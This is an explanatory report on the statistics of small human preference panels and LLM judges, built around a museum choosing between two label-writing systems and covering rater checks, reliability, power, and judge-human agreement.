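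The museum runs a pilot with two people from outside the panel and five objects from outside the sample, to see whether the people understand the question and how long they take to judge a pair. It keeps these votes out of the results because it may reword the question after seeing them.

The plan needs about a page. It specifies the main measure (here A's share of the 150 votes), how to handle ties, when to exclude a rater, and what result would lead the museum to choose A. Writing this down before the vote prevents the museum from trying several analyses and keeping the one it likes.

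Brown and colleagues registered their design publicly and listed the main changes they made later, such as adding the teachers' hints. After looking at the data, they also replaced their planned scores, which ran from 0 for the worst hint to 100 for the best, with ranks, because a few terrible hints for one piece of code had pushed up the scores of all the other hints for that code. This was sensible, but a less careful team could make the same kind of change to get the answer it wanted, and readers can judge such a change only if the researchers report it.

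Software can enforce some of a panel's procedures. *PANEL* (Spanio, Poltronieri and Rocamora, 2026) presents a free platform that a laboratory installs on its own server. The platform shows two outputs for the same prompt side by side and calculates win rates and Bradley–Terry strengths. It keeps pilot responses separate and locks the study's structure once collection starts. Researchers can add attention checks, and the platform flags people who finish implausibly fast, give the same answer to every item on a scale, or take part twice. Researchers can leave flagged sessions out of the exported data, which makes it even more important to write the exclusion rule beforehand.

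### Length and confident style

Shuffling which side of the screen each output appears on doesn't remove a bias toward a feature of the text itself. If raters like long labels and system A produces long ones, A has an advantage on either side.

People differ in the length they prefer. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, found that human annotators favoured longer responses especially often in Hindi. Length and content varied together in its data, so some of the longer responses may have been better. The Java teachers ranked hints of 80 to 160 words about four or five places higher, out of 25, than shorter or longer ones, and very short hints did particularly badly. The museum's 80-word target removes most of the effect of length. Without a target, the museum could report the win rate separately for pairs of similar length.

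Confident wording is harder to deal with because it affects how accurate a text seems. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared the errors that crowd workers found in models' answers with those that experts found. The crowd workers missed factual errors, especially when the answer sounded assertive. When the models were told to be less assertive, the experts found fewer factual errors than in ordinary answers, but the crowd workers reported more. A panel may therefore prefer "This bowl held wine" to "This bowl may have held wine" even when the record supports only the cautious version. This is another reason for the curator's separate check.

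### Checking agreement and consistency

All five raters judge all 30 pairs, so the museum can calculate Krippendorff's α. It should also count how the votes split. If every rater tossed a coin for each pair, about 2 of the 30 pairs would be unanimous, 9 would split four to one and 19 would split three to two. Ten unanimous pairs would be good evidence that the raters are responding to something in the labels. In a larger study, where raters mostly see different pairs, a shared subset of perhaps 20 pairs allows the same check.

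The museum can check whether raters agree with themselves, which agreement between raters doesn't show, by giving each rater six of the pairs again with the sides swapped. A rater who always clicks on the left will choose the other system all six times. A rater who clicks at random has an 11% chance of matching at least five of the six earlier choices, so six repeats won't reliably catch random clicking. Honest raters will also change their minds about labels that are equally good. Repeating a few other pairs without swapping them helps to separate the causes, since a side habit produces reversals only on the swapped pairs. The main result excludes the repeats because they would count some objects twice.

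Memory complicates this check. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, tested position bias only in LLM evaluators because people may remember a sentence or their earlier verdict when the same pair returns in reverse order. A rater who remembers choosing the label about the wedding will look more consistent than they are. Leaving at least 15 pairs before a repeat helps, but the result is still a best-case estimate of the rater's consistency.

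### What reading times can show

Brown and colleagues estimated that raters took 28 seconds on average to decide between two hints totaling 100 words, and 46 seconds when the hints totaled 500 words. Reading 500 words would take 126 seconds at 238 words a minute, which they cite as a normal reading speed, so raters evidently didn't read most long hints in full.

The researchers defend the votes by arguing that a teacher can reject a hint as too long for a student without finishing it, that the raters were probably used to skimming, and that they saw each hint two or three times on average. These are fair points, but they also mean that part of the penalty for long hints may reflect the teachers' patience, which could differ from that of a student who is stuck.

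Except for repeats, the museum's raters see each pair for the first time. Reading two 80-word labels takes about 40 seconds at 240 words per minute, and reading the catalogue record as well takes longer. A typical time of 10 seconds would therefore be a warning that raters may not be reading everything, though the pilot is a better guide for setting the cut-off.

### Misfit statistics

When there are many items, a *misfit* statistic can show which raters depart from the group. One common version, *infit*, compares a rater's choices with the probabilities from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's votes:

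infit = Σ(x − p)² / Σp(1 − p)

For each comparison, x is 1 if the rater chose the first item and 0 if not, and p is the model's probability that the rater would choose the first item. A fit statistic of 1 means the rater's choices differed from the model's predictions about as often as expected.

Suppose a rater makes ten comparisons in which the model gives the favourite an 80% chance. Choosing the favourite eight times gives an infit of 1. Choosing it only five times gives 2.1, and choosing it all ten times gives 0.25, which means the rater agreed with the group more closely than the model predicted. As Whitehouse and Pollitt point out, organisers can calculate infit during judging and act on problems before the study ends. They can also calculate it for each item, where a high value means that raters disagree about that essay or label.

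Infit is of little use to the museum because the model covers only two systems. If A's overall win rate is 60%, the model sets p = 0.6 for every comparison, and a rater who tosses coins gets an infit of about 1.08, close to everyone else's. The museum would do better to count how often each rater sides with the majority of the other four, leaving out the pairs on which those four split evenly. A rater who tosses coins would side with the majority about half the time.

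### Careless raters and informed disagreement

A rater with a high infit may be careless or may hold a different view. Brown and colleagues did not exclude anyone for high infit. They found no evidence that the raters who departed most from the group were also the fastest (p = 0.69), or that teaching experience predicted agreement (p = 0.60), though with so few raters these tests could have missed modest effects.

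A clearer case comes from studies in which examiners compared school English essays. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, reanalysed the data and report that the original researchers excluded one judge, who agreed poorly with the others and averaged one second per decision. Nobody can compare two essays in a second, even if they have seen them before. Either sign alone would have been weaker evidence, since a quick judge may already know the essays and a judge who disagrees may have noticed something the others missed.

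The checks work best in combination:

| Check | Careless rater | Rater with a different view |
|---|---|---|
| Time per pair | Often too short to read both | Similar to the others |
| Side chosen | Sometimes nearly always the same | About half left, half right |
| Repeated pairs | Many reversals | Mostly the same choice |
| Agreement with the majority | About half the time | Can be well below half |
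| Reasons given | Vague or missing | Specific to the two labels |

Random clicking doesn't produce agreement well below half, so a rater who opposes the majority on 24 of 30 pairs is almost certainly responding to the labels, or has misread the question and is choosing the worse item in each pair. The museum can ask this rater to explain a few choices.

If it is unclear whether a rater was careless, it is usually better to keep their votes, because removing a thoughtful dissenter can make a divided panel look united. If four raters prefer A 62.5% of the time and the fifth clicks at random, the panel's win rate for A only drops to 60%. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, replaced 30% of simulated votes with random choices and found little effect on the ranking when the other votes were moderately noisy.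 Real careless raters may do more harm if their choices aren't random, for instance if they always pick the longer text. The museum should apply the exclusion rule from its plan and publish the result with and without the excluded votes.

When raters split, the overall win rate can be misleading. Suppose the five raters choose A 24, 23, 22, 11 and 10 times out of 30. A wins 90 of the 150 votes, or 60%. If every rater had the same 60% preference for A, each rater's count would normally fall between 13 and 23, but three of these five are outside that range. Three raters prefer A's labels 77% of the time, and the other two prefer B's 65% of the time. The museum should report each rater's count, the number of pairs at each vote split, and any reasons the raters gave. If the two who prefer B are the only ones who rarely visit museums, their preferences may matter most for the museum's question,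 though two people are too few to show that infrequent visitors generally prefer B.

### Scale separation reliability

Panels that rank many items often report *scale separation reliability* (SSR), the share of the spread in the estimated strengths that isn't due to error:

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD² is the variance of the Bradley–Terry strengths, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. If the strengths have a standard deviation of 1.5 and each has a standard error of 0.67, SSR is (2.25 − 0.45) / 2.25 = 0.80.

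Brown and colleagues found SSRs of 0.73, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.60 for four pieces of code. They treated 0.7 as sufficient, so three of the four passed. None of the four reached the threshold of 0.8 that Kinnear and colleagues recommend.

Kinnear and colleagues based this advice on the original votes from 101 judging sessions. For the 64 sessions known not to have used adaptive pairing, they split the raters randomly into two groups, fitted a model to each group's votes, and correlated the two sets of strengths. They repeated this 100 times per session and took the median correlation, called split-halves reliability. Of the 35 sessions where the SSR of one half was above 0.8, 32 had a correlation above 0.7 between the halves.

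They also suggest collecting about ten times as many comparisons as there are items. Each comparison involves two items, so each item appears about 20 times. Misreading the rule as ten appearances per item would halve the number of comparisons. For 25 hints, the rule gives 250 comparisons, and eight raters making 31 each would produce 248.

The rule doesn't guarantee a reliable scale. In three sessions where people compared coffee, ice cream or pizza, SSR stayed below 0.8 even with more than 100 appearances per item, perhaps because people like different foods. The museum also can't use the rule to work out how many votes it needs to separate two systems, since that depends on how close the systems are.

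In one session with nine novice raters, the scale separation reliability (SSR) was 0.76, but the split-halves correlation was only 0.26. The basic Bradley–Terry model treats every vote as independent, even votes from the same rater, so one consistent rater could produce a high SSR alone. A small panel should therefore report the split-halves correlation or each rater's results alongside SSR.

### Why adaptive pairing can inflate reliability

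Some platforms pair items *adaptively*, using earlier votes to match items that seem close in quality. This can save votes, because comparing an excellent essay with a dreadful one reveals very little. But adaptive pairing also tends to exaggerate the differences between items.

Hamilton and Tawn explain how too few comparisons can inflate scale separation reliability (SSR). When judges compare two strong essays, they have to pick one, and the model then gives the winner a very high strength because it beat a strong opponent. Many comparisons between the two would correct this, but most studies have only a few. The estimated strengths therefore spread too far apart, which raises both their variance (SD²) and SSR.

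*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) shows by simulation that adaptive pairing can give a scale separation reliability (SSR) above 0.8 even when the votes are random. Some essays win their first few comparisons by luck. The algorithm then matches them with other lucky essays, and the winners of those comparisons look stronger still. This spreads the essays across a wide scale that appears reliable, even though there are no consistent differences between them.

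The same thing happened with real votes in the essay studies. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) compared adaptive with non-adaptive pairing on English essays. Judges also compared every pair of essays in a small subset, to measure how far the adaptive scale had stretched. The adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97. In the final figures, published later, correcting for the stretching lowered this to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the non-adaptive study.

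Both studies used the same 150 essays. Hamilton and Tawn report that the standard deviation of the estimated strengths was 4.65 with adaptive pairing, 1.77 with random pairing and 1.52 with all the votes combined. Adding a few fictitious wins to every possible pairing, which is similar to the usual remedy for items that never win, reduced the adaptive figure to 1.91.

Adaptive pairing may still have been more efficient, since its 0.84 was higher than random pairing's 0.72, but the two studies used different judges. The scale from random pairing was no less valid, since it correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

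Brown and colleagues' platform also paired hints adaptively, so their reliabilities of 0.60 to 0.76 may be too high, as may the 0.97 that Whitehouse and Pollitt reported for the geography essays. A small panel that wants to rank many outputs should pair them at random and show each about equally often. If it pairs adaptively, it can ask a second group of raters to judge a random set of pairs and check whether the first group's ranking predicts their choices.

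## How many comparisons does a small panel need?

Suppose 30 objects get one vote each and the votes are independent, like separate coin tosses. The *exact binomial test* gives the chance of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed if the two systems are equally good. That chance is 9.9% for a 20 to 10 split and 4.3% for a 21 to 9 split, counting both directions. So at least 21 of the 30 votes must go to one system for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test counts both directions because the museum would also want to know if B were better.

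With so few votes, the museum would usually miss a modest difference. If raters prefer A 60% of the time, A has only about an 18% chance of winning the 21 or more of 30 votes needed for a significant result. Any significant win would also overstate A's true win rate by at least 10 points, because 21 of 30 is 70%.

### Votes needed to detect a given win rate

A study's *power* is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. The *preference margin*, δ, is how far the true win rate is from 50%, so a 60% win rate has a margin of 0.10.

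With n independent votes and a fairly close contest, the observed win rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. A significant result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For the observed rate to pass that line 90% of the time, the true rate must be another 1.28 standard errors further out:

δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

Solving for n gives

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

For 80% power, 0.84 replaces 1.28 and the 2.63 becomes 1.96.

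| True win rate | Margin (δ) | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 87 | 117 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 49 | 66 |

Detecting a margin half as large takes four times as many votes. If the museum's 150 votes were independent, they would give 90% power to detect a win rate of about 63%.

### Repeated votes on the same pair

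The museum's votes aren't independent, because five raters judge each pair. If A's label for a bowl is clearly better, most of the five will choose it, and the fifth vote reveals little that the first four didn't. The *design effect* measures how much this inflates the variance of the win rate. With m votes per pair and a correlation of ρ between votes on the same pair,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

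Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the *effective number of votes*, which *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) traces to Kish (1965). With five votes per pair and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The museum's 150 votes therefore carry as much information as about 68 independent votes, and the smallest win rate the museum can detect rises from 63% to about 70%.

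When each system wins about half the votes, a correlation of 0.3 means two raters agree on 65% of pairs instead of the 50% expected by chance. In that case, the correlation is also close to Krippendorff's α, so the museum can replace the assumed value with the α it calculates from its own votes.

The correction can change whether a result is statistically significant. In the divided panel described earlier, A won 90 of the 150 votes. The p-value would be about 0.02 if the votes were independent, but it is about 0.10 with 68 effective votes.

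Agreement between raters makes the verdict on each object more certain, but it reduces the effective number of votes. The museum wants to know which system will write better labels for the rest of its collection, and it has compared them on only 30 objects. If the raters always agreed, five votes on an object would count as exactly one.

### More objects or more raters?

With a correlation of 0.3, 30 objects can yield at most 100 effective votes, no matter how many raters judge them. That is enough to detect a win rate of 66%, but the museum would need more objects to detect 60%.

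Raters can limit the result in the same way, because one person's taste affects all of that person's votes and makes them correlated too. Counting both sources,

effective votes = 1 / (ρₒ/nₒ + ρᵣ/nᵣ + (1 − ρₒ − ρᵣ)/n)

Here nₒ is the number of objects, nᵣ the number of raters and n the total number of votes. The correlation between different raters' votes on one object is ρₒ, and the correlation between one rater's votes on different objects is ρᵣ. The table compares four ways to collect 150 votes if ρₒ is 0.3 and ρᵣ is only 0.05. (That value of ρᵣ means that raters' personal win rates for A have a standard deviation of about 11 points.)

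| Raters | Objects | Votes per rater | Effective votes | Detectable win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 41 | 75% |
| 30 | 30 | 5 | 62 | 71% |
| 5 | 150 | 30 | 61 | 71% |
| 30 | 150 | 5 | 125 | 64% |

The museum would learn most from 30 visitors who each judge five different objects. However, it could no longer check individual raters, because five votes per person are too few. The figures for five raters are also too favorable, because five people give only a rough estimate of how much raters vary.

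Adding new objects can also take a lot of work, for instance if a curator has to check each label against the catalogue. If preparing an object takes as much work as c votes, and raters' personal leanings are small, the best number of votes per object is about √(c(1 − ρₒ)/ρₒ). With ρₒ at 0.3, that is one or two votes when c = 1 and three or four when c = 5.

Published studies disagree about whether to use a fixed number of ratings to cover more items or to rate each item more times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, in machine translation, rating n documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that fewer items with as many as 100 responses each could give more reproducible results. The best split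 depends partly on what is being measured. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), measures sensitive to the spread of opinion on each item needed 40 to 100 responses per item on two of the datasets. The museum's win rate is a plain average of votes, so votes on new objects improve it more than repeated votes on old ones.

### What five raters can show about other people

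*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on who is on the panel. Three Bangla speakers rated eight systems' emoji summaries of 290 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. A standard test that treated these three people as the only raters of interest found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of systems. When the researchers treated them as a sample of possible raters, none of the 28 differences was significant.

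Leaving out one of the three raters changed the winning system in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku's rank varied from first to last. The raters differed in taste. One gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, while another showed no significant preference for longer summaries.

Sadab and Sakhawat used the same kind of reliability formula as Anand, with raters in place of LLM judges. They calculated that three raters could never reach a reliability of 0.8 on this task, however many sentences they rated, and that 27 raters would be needed for the 290 sentences. Even 27 looks too low, because it appears to be based on the raw spread of the systems' averages, which includes noise from the raters. The raters' disagreement about the systems was larger than the differences between those averages, so a standard estimate of the real spread between systems would be zero. Only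 0.34 points separated the best of the eight systems from the worst, so a small panel could do better when the systems differ more.

The museum's divided panel has the same weakness. Its five raters chose A 24, 23, 22, 11 and 10 times out of 30. Treating each rater's rate of choosing A as one observation gives an average of 60%, with a 95% interval from 31% to 89%. These five people chose A more often overall, but the result doesn't establish that most visitors would.

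Resampling makes it easier to see which claims the votes support. A script draws a new panel from the existing data, calculates A's win rate, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results forms an interval. There are three ways to draw the data:

- Draw 30 objects with replacement, keeping all five votes on each. The interval covers new objects judged by the same people.
- Draw five raters with replacement, keeping all 30 votes from each. The interval covers new people judging the same objects.
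- Draw both objects and raters, and use the votes where they cross. The interval covers new people and new objects, which is what the museum cares about.

Drawing single votes would treat all 150 votes as independent and make the interval too narrow. The difference can be large. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, keeping track of raters across items raised the number of responses needed for significance on several measures from 500 to 2,500.

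Resampling raters understates the variation among them when the panel is small. For the divided panel, it gives an interval of roughly 42% to 78%, compared with the 31% to 89% above. With five raters, it is safer to report the wider interval.

If the museum repeats the study, it should recruit new raters and draw new objects. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication needs new samples of both people and stimuli, because the first result may have depended on peculiarities of the original stimuli.

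### How close are real systems?

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measured preference margins in public votes from Chatbot Arena. Six (17.6%) of the 34 model pairs with at least 200 non-tied votes had a margin of 0.10 or less. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which takes about 500 votes to detect.

Most of the pairs were much easier. The median margin across all 34 was 0.321, a win rate of 82%, which takes only 26 votes. Lee writes in the abstract that most comparisons have small margins, but these figures don't support that. Lee also notes that pairs with a clear winner tended to get more votes, so the sample may contain too many easy pairs. A team choosing between two finalists, as the museum is, will probably face a closer contest than most of these.

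Lee also found that win rates varied less between curated prompts. For the same pairs of models, the variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as high in Chatbot Arena as on MT-bench's fixed questions (0.102 against 0.066). Part of this gap comes from how the variance was calculated. Nearly every Arena prompt had only one vote per pair of models, so the noise in single votes counted as variation between prompts. MT-bench had several votes per question, and Lee counted their noise separately, as 0.015. Adding that to MT-bench's variance lowers the ratio to about 1.3. Curated prompts may still save votes, but the resulting win rate applies only to that kind of prompt, so a museum that tested only its best-documented objects would learn little about the others.

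Moving votes between types of prompt rarely helped. Lee proved that when the difference between two systems is spread evenly over prompt types, no allocation does much better than giving each type votes in proportion to how common it is. Lee also tried a two-stage method, which uses some votes to find the types where the systems differ most and puts the rest there. It didn't improve average power on Chatbot Arena, but it raised it from 6.7% to 8.1% on MT-bench, with most of the gain in a few pairs. The method can also change what the comparison measures. If the museum moved its votes to coins because A and B differ most there, the result would describe only labels for coins.

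Lee reports that correlation between votes made almost no difference, but more than 99.9% of the Arena prompts had only one vote for a given pair of models, so the finding doesn't apply to a panel whose members all judge the same objects.

### Why a pilot is a poor guide to the margin

Lee recommends collecting a pilot of 30 to 100 votes, estimating δ from it, and putting the estimate into the formula. In Lee's example, one system wins 56% of 50 votes, so the estimated margin is 0.06 and the full study needs about 731 votes.

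But 28 wins out of 50 are compatible with any true win rate from about 42% to 69%. Around 70 votes would be enough to detect a difference if the true rate were 69%, but there would be no difference to detect if it were 50%.

The problem remains when there is a real and useful difference. If the true win rate is 60%, the right number is 263 votes. About 69% of 50-vote pilots would give between 27 and 33 wins, and the formula would produce sample sizes from about 1,640 votes down to about 100. The other pilots would be further off. If the two systems were equal, nearly half of 50-vote pilots would show a margin above 0.05, Lee's rough threshold for a feasible study.

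Lee found that margins after the first 50 votes correlated at 0.93 with final margins, which suggests that a pilot can separate lopsided contests from close ones. But the correlation is high partly because the margins varied widely, so it doesn't show that 50 votes can distinguish a 55% win rate from a 60% one. The museum would need to make that distinction to set its budget.

A better starting point is the smallest difference that would change the decision. If system A costs more and is worth buying only if people prefer it at least 60% of the time, the museum should plan for 263 effective votes. With five raters per object and a correlation of 0.3, that means about 580 votes on 116 objects, before allowing for raters' personal leanings. A pilot is still useful for testing the procedure and estimating the share of ties. If the museum can collect only 150 votes, it can report the smallest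 margin the study could have detected, as Lee also advises.

### Two studies that state their power

In *SceneSmith*, Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues (2026) tested a program that builds 3D indoor scenes from written descriptions. They collected 3,051 responses from 205 people, who each compared 15 pairs of scenes. They state that the study had 95% power to detect win rates of at least 63%, and that detecting rates of 53–55% would take 6 to 18 times as many comparisons. The formula gives a similar threshold. Each comparison of room-sized scenes had about 220 votes, enough to detect a win rate of 62% with 95% power.

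The votes in each comparison were also close to independent, because they came from many people and were spread over 179 room descriptions. A five-person panel with 220 votes would have much less statistical power.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription*, wanted to rank 24 systems that turn piano recordings into sheet music. The formula for comparing two systems doesn't apply to a ranking of 24, so they simulated whole studies. They counted a simulated study as successful if its ranking and top five were stable and different ways of combining the votes agreed. With 30 comparisons per listener, studies with 60 listeners succeeded 87% of the time and studies with 80 listeners succeeded 92% of the time. The researchers aimed for 100 listeners and got 106, who made 3,180 choices.

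That is only about 12 votes for each of the 276 possible pairs of systems. The study had enough votes to recover the overall order, but not to show which of two neighbouring systems was better. A simulation also depends on its assumptions about how far apart the systems are and how noisy people's choices are.

Simulation is also useful for small panels because most power formulas don't cover studies in which a sample of people responds to a sample of items (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018, *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*). The museum could simulate its own design by giving each object and each rater a random leaning towards A or B, generating votes, running the planned test, and counting how often the test detects a 60% win rate.

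### Why a null result does not show equality

Suppose A wins 81 of the 150 votes, or 54%. With 68 effective votes, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 66%. The difference isn't significant, but the interval includes both a tie and a clear win for A. Lee suggests calling such a comparison underpowered and warns against concluding that the systems are equal.

An *equivalence test* can support a claim that two systems are nearly equal. The museum first decides which true win rates are too close to 50% for the difference to matter, for example those between 40% and 60%. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out rates of 40% or less and one to rule out rates of 60% or more. If both are significant at the 5% level, the museum can call the systems equivalent within 10 points. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the win rate lies entirely between 40% and 60%.

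If two systems are truly equal, a panel needs about 271 effective votes for a 90% chance of showing that the win rate is within 10 points of 50%, and about 1,080 to show that it is within 5. The museum has 68 effective votes, so its 90% interval is almost 20 points wide, and only an exact split of 75 to 75 would meet the 10-point limit.

The full SceneSmith program beat a version without its critic, a component that reviews each draft scene, in only 51.8% of realism comparisons. Pfaff and colleagues call the two versions' preference scores similar and note that the simpler one is 70% cheaper. The 90% interval runs from about 46% to 57%, so the versions would count as equivalent if the limit were 10 points either side of 50%, but not if it were 5. These limits are only illustrative, because researchers should choose theirs before they see the votes.

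Outputs with equivalent win rates aren't necessarily interchangeable. A could win nearly every comparison for coins and lose nearly every one for pottery, and still have an overall win rate of 50%.

### Several comparisons and early looks

Each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. With ten independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40%. The risk grows if the museum adds more systems or tests coins, pottery and paintings separately.

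The *Bonferroni* correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The *Holm* correction also keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but detects at least as many differences. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method, which Pfaff and colleagues used for 28 tests, instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and counts the k smallest as significant. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, only the first is significant under Holm, but the first three are under Benjamini–Hochberg.

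These corrections increase the number of votes needed. When three systems are compared in pairs, a Bonferroni correction raises the votes needed to detect a 60% win rate from 263 to about 338 per pairing. The corrections also don't make up for having too few raters. In Sadab and Sakhawat's study, 13 of the 19 significant differences survived a Holm correction, but none was significant when the raters were treated as a sample from a larger population.

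Checking the result during the vote is also a form of multiple testing. If the museum tested after every 30 independent votes and stopped at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm by 150 votes would be about 14%. The museum should fix the number of votes in advance or use a method designed for early stopping.

### How ties affect the number of comparisons

The formula excludes ties. In Lee's data, the median share of ties was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for pairs with a margin of at most 0.10. At the 21.1% rate, getting 263 votes for one system or the other takes about 333 comparisons.

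Counting a tie as half a win for each system gives the same evidence as dropping the ties, provided the variance is calculated correctly. Lee found that half-wins shrink the margin and concluded that they increase the number of votes needed, but half-wins also vary less than full wins. In the earlier example with 40 wins for A, 20 for B and 40 ties, dropping the ties gives a p-value of about 0.01. Entering the result as 60 wins out of 100 gives about 0.06, because the binomial test treats the half-wins as full votes and so overstates the variance.

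Forcing raters to choose can increase the number of comparisons needed. Suppose raters see no difference in 40% of pairs and prefer A in two thirds of the rest. Forced guesses would lower A's win rate from 67% to 60%, so the museum would need 263 comparisons. With a tie option, it would need about 158, including ties, provided raters don't use ties to avoid hard decisions.

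## How closely do LLM judges agree with human raters?

An LLM judge's rate of agreement with human raters means little without the rate at which the raters agree with each other on the same items. The museum's judge compares the same 30 pairs of labels as the five raters. Suppose its verdict matches a rater's vote 65% of the time. If votes on the same pair have a correlation of 0.3, as assumed earlier, two raters also match each other only 65% of the time, so the judge agrees with a rater as often as another rater would. If two raters matched each other 90% of the time, 65% would be a bad result for the judge.

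### Comparing a judge with a second expert

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures for professional work. The OpenAI benchmark contains tasks from 44 occupations, and each task takes a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by models and by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so the researchers also built an automatic grader based on GPT-5.

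Agreement was 65.7% between the grader and an expert, and 70.8% between two experts. A score is 1 if the model's work is preferred, 0 if the professional's is preferred, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two scores, so a tie against a win counts as half.

A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so the five-point gap is larger than it looks. Measured from a 50% baseline, the LLM grader achieved about three quarters of the experts' agreement (15.7 points, against 20.8 for the experts).

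Agreement also depends on which models' work the experts compared with the professional's. If experts prefer the professional's work 80% of the time, a grader that always picks it will agree with them 80% of the time without assessing the work at all. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from the professional's. It was lower for strong OpenAI models, possibly because the grader favours work like its own.

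Weighted κ and ordinal α are designed for ordered scores like these three-level ones and would have corrected for chance, though Patwardhan and colleagues argue that κ and α are less directly applicable here. The 65.7% figure excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader couldn't handle reliably, for example because they needed internet access. The researchers don't treat the grader as a full substitute for experts.

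The rate at which human experts agree with each other is a useful comparison for an LLM judge, but a judge can exceed it. Suppose that on every task, four in five experts would prefer the same one of two pieces of work. Two experts chosen at random then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a judge that always picks the more popular piece agrees with a random expert 80% of the time. In GDPval, two experts agree 71% of the time, so such a judge would agree with a random expert between 71% and 82% of the time, leaving ties aside, depending on whether the disagreement is spread over all the tasks or concentrated in a few.

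### Why 85% agreement can go with a κ of 0.48

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, using the same pairwise prompt for every judge. It collected about 541,000 verdicts in March and April 2026. The judges ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

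| Benchmark | What the judge has to match | Items | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench | People's votes on two chatbot answers | 2,391 | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench | Which of two answers is objectively correct | 350 | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench | Which answer the benchmark marks as better | 2,981 | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 |

The MT-bench row looks odd. A judge with about 85% raw agreement had a κ of only about 0.48. Norman and colleagues explain the gap by chance agreement, which they put at one third because there are three possible verdicts (the first answer, the second answer or a tie). But with those numbers the formula gives

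κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

κ would be as low as 0.48 only if chance agreement were about 71%. The people and the judge would then both have to give one particular verdict of the three more than 80% of the time, but Norman and colleagues describe the labels as balanced.

Ties are a much more likely explanation. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that a person called a tie. Norman and colleagues don't state whether κ does too, but a chance level of one third only makes sense if ties count as a third verdict. If so, κ falls whenever the judge picks a winner in a comparison that the person called a tie, while the raw figure stays the same. A κ of 0.48 with chance agreement of one third implies that judge and person gave the same verdict about 65% of the time. This fits well with Zheng and colleagues' figures for GPT-4 on MT-bench, which were 85% agreement without ties and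 66% with them.

The JudgeBench results also suggest that raw agreement and κ were calculated from different sets of verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower κ (0.841 against 0.875). Both judges matched nearly every label, so each must have chosen each side at about the same rate as the other, which makes chance agreement nearly the same for both. If both measures used the same verdicts, the judge with the higher raw agreement would therefore also have the higher κ.

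Norman and colleagues call the κ of 0.48 moderate, which it is by the usual labels. But in Zheng and colleagues' study, two people gave the same verdict 63% of the time with ties included, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.45 if chance agreement is one third. The two studies didn't use exactly the same comparisons, so the difference between 0.45 and 0.48 means little, but the similar values suggest that these judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

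Norman and colleagues recommend making κ or α the main figure, which is sound advice as long as the human κ appears next to it and the raw agreement figure covers the same items. Evaluators should also report how they treated ties, since that choice alone can change raw agreement by almost 20 points.

### When a benchmark can't separate good judges

If people agree with each other at a κ of about 0.45, a better judge has little room to score higher on MT-bench. GPT-4o scored 0.451, and GPT-5.4, released almost two years later, scored 0.457. On JudgeBench, where one answer is correct, they scored 0.309 and 0.606.

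Judges' ranks on MT-bench could easily change, because neighbouring judges differed in κ by about 0.006 on average, while the standard error of a single κ is about 0.015 even if all 2,391 comparisons are independent. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Part of that drop reflects the narrow spread of scores on MT-bench, and part reflects a real difference between predicting which answer people prefer and working out which is correct.

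Norman and colleagues also turned off or sharply limited the built-in reasoning that many recent models write before they answer. They did this to keep the judges comparable and to leave space for the verdict. However, two Gemini models kept a small reasoning allowance, and MiniMax M2.7 had no restriction. Judges that reason at length could do better, particularly on JudgeBench's mathematics and coding problems, so the κ values may understate what these models can do.

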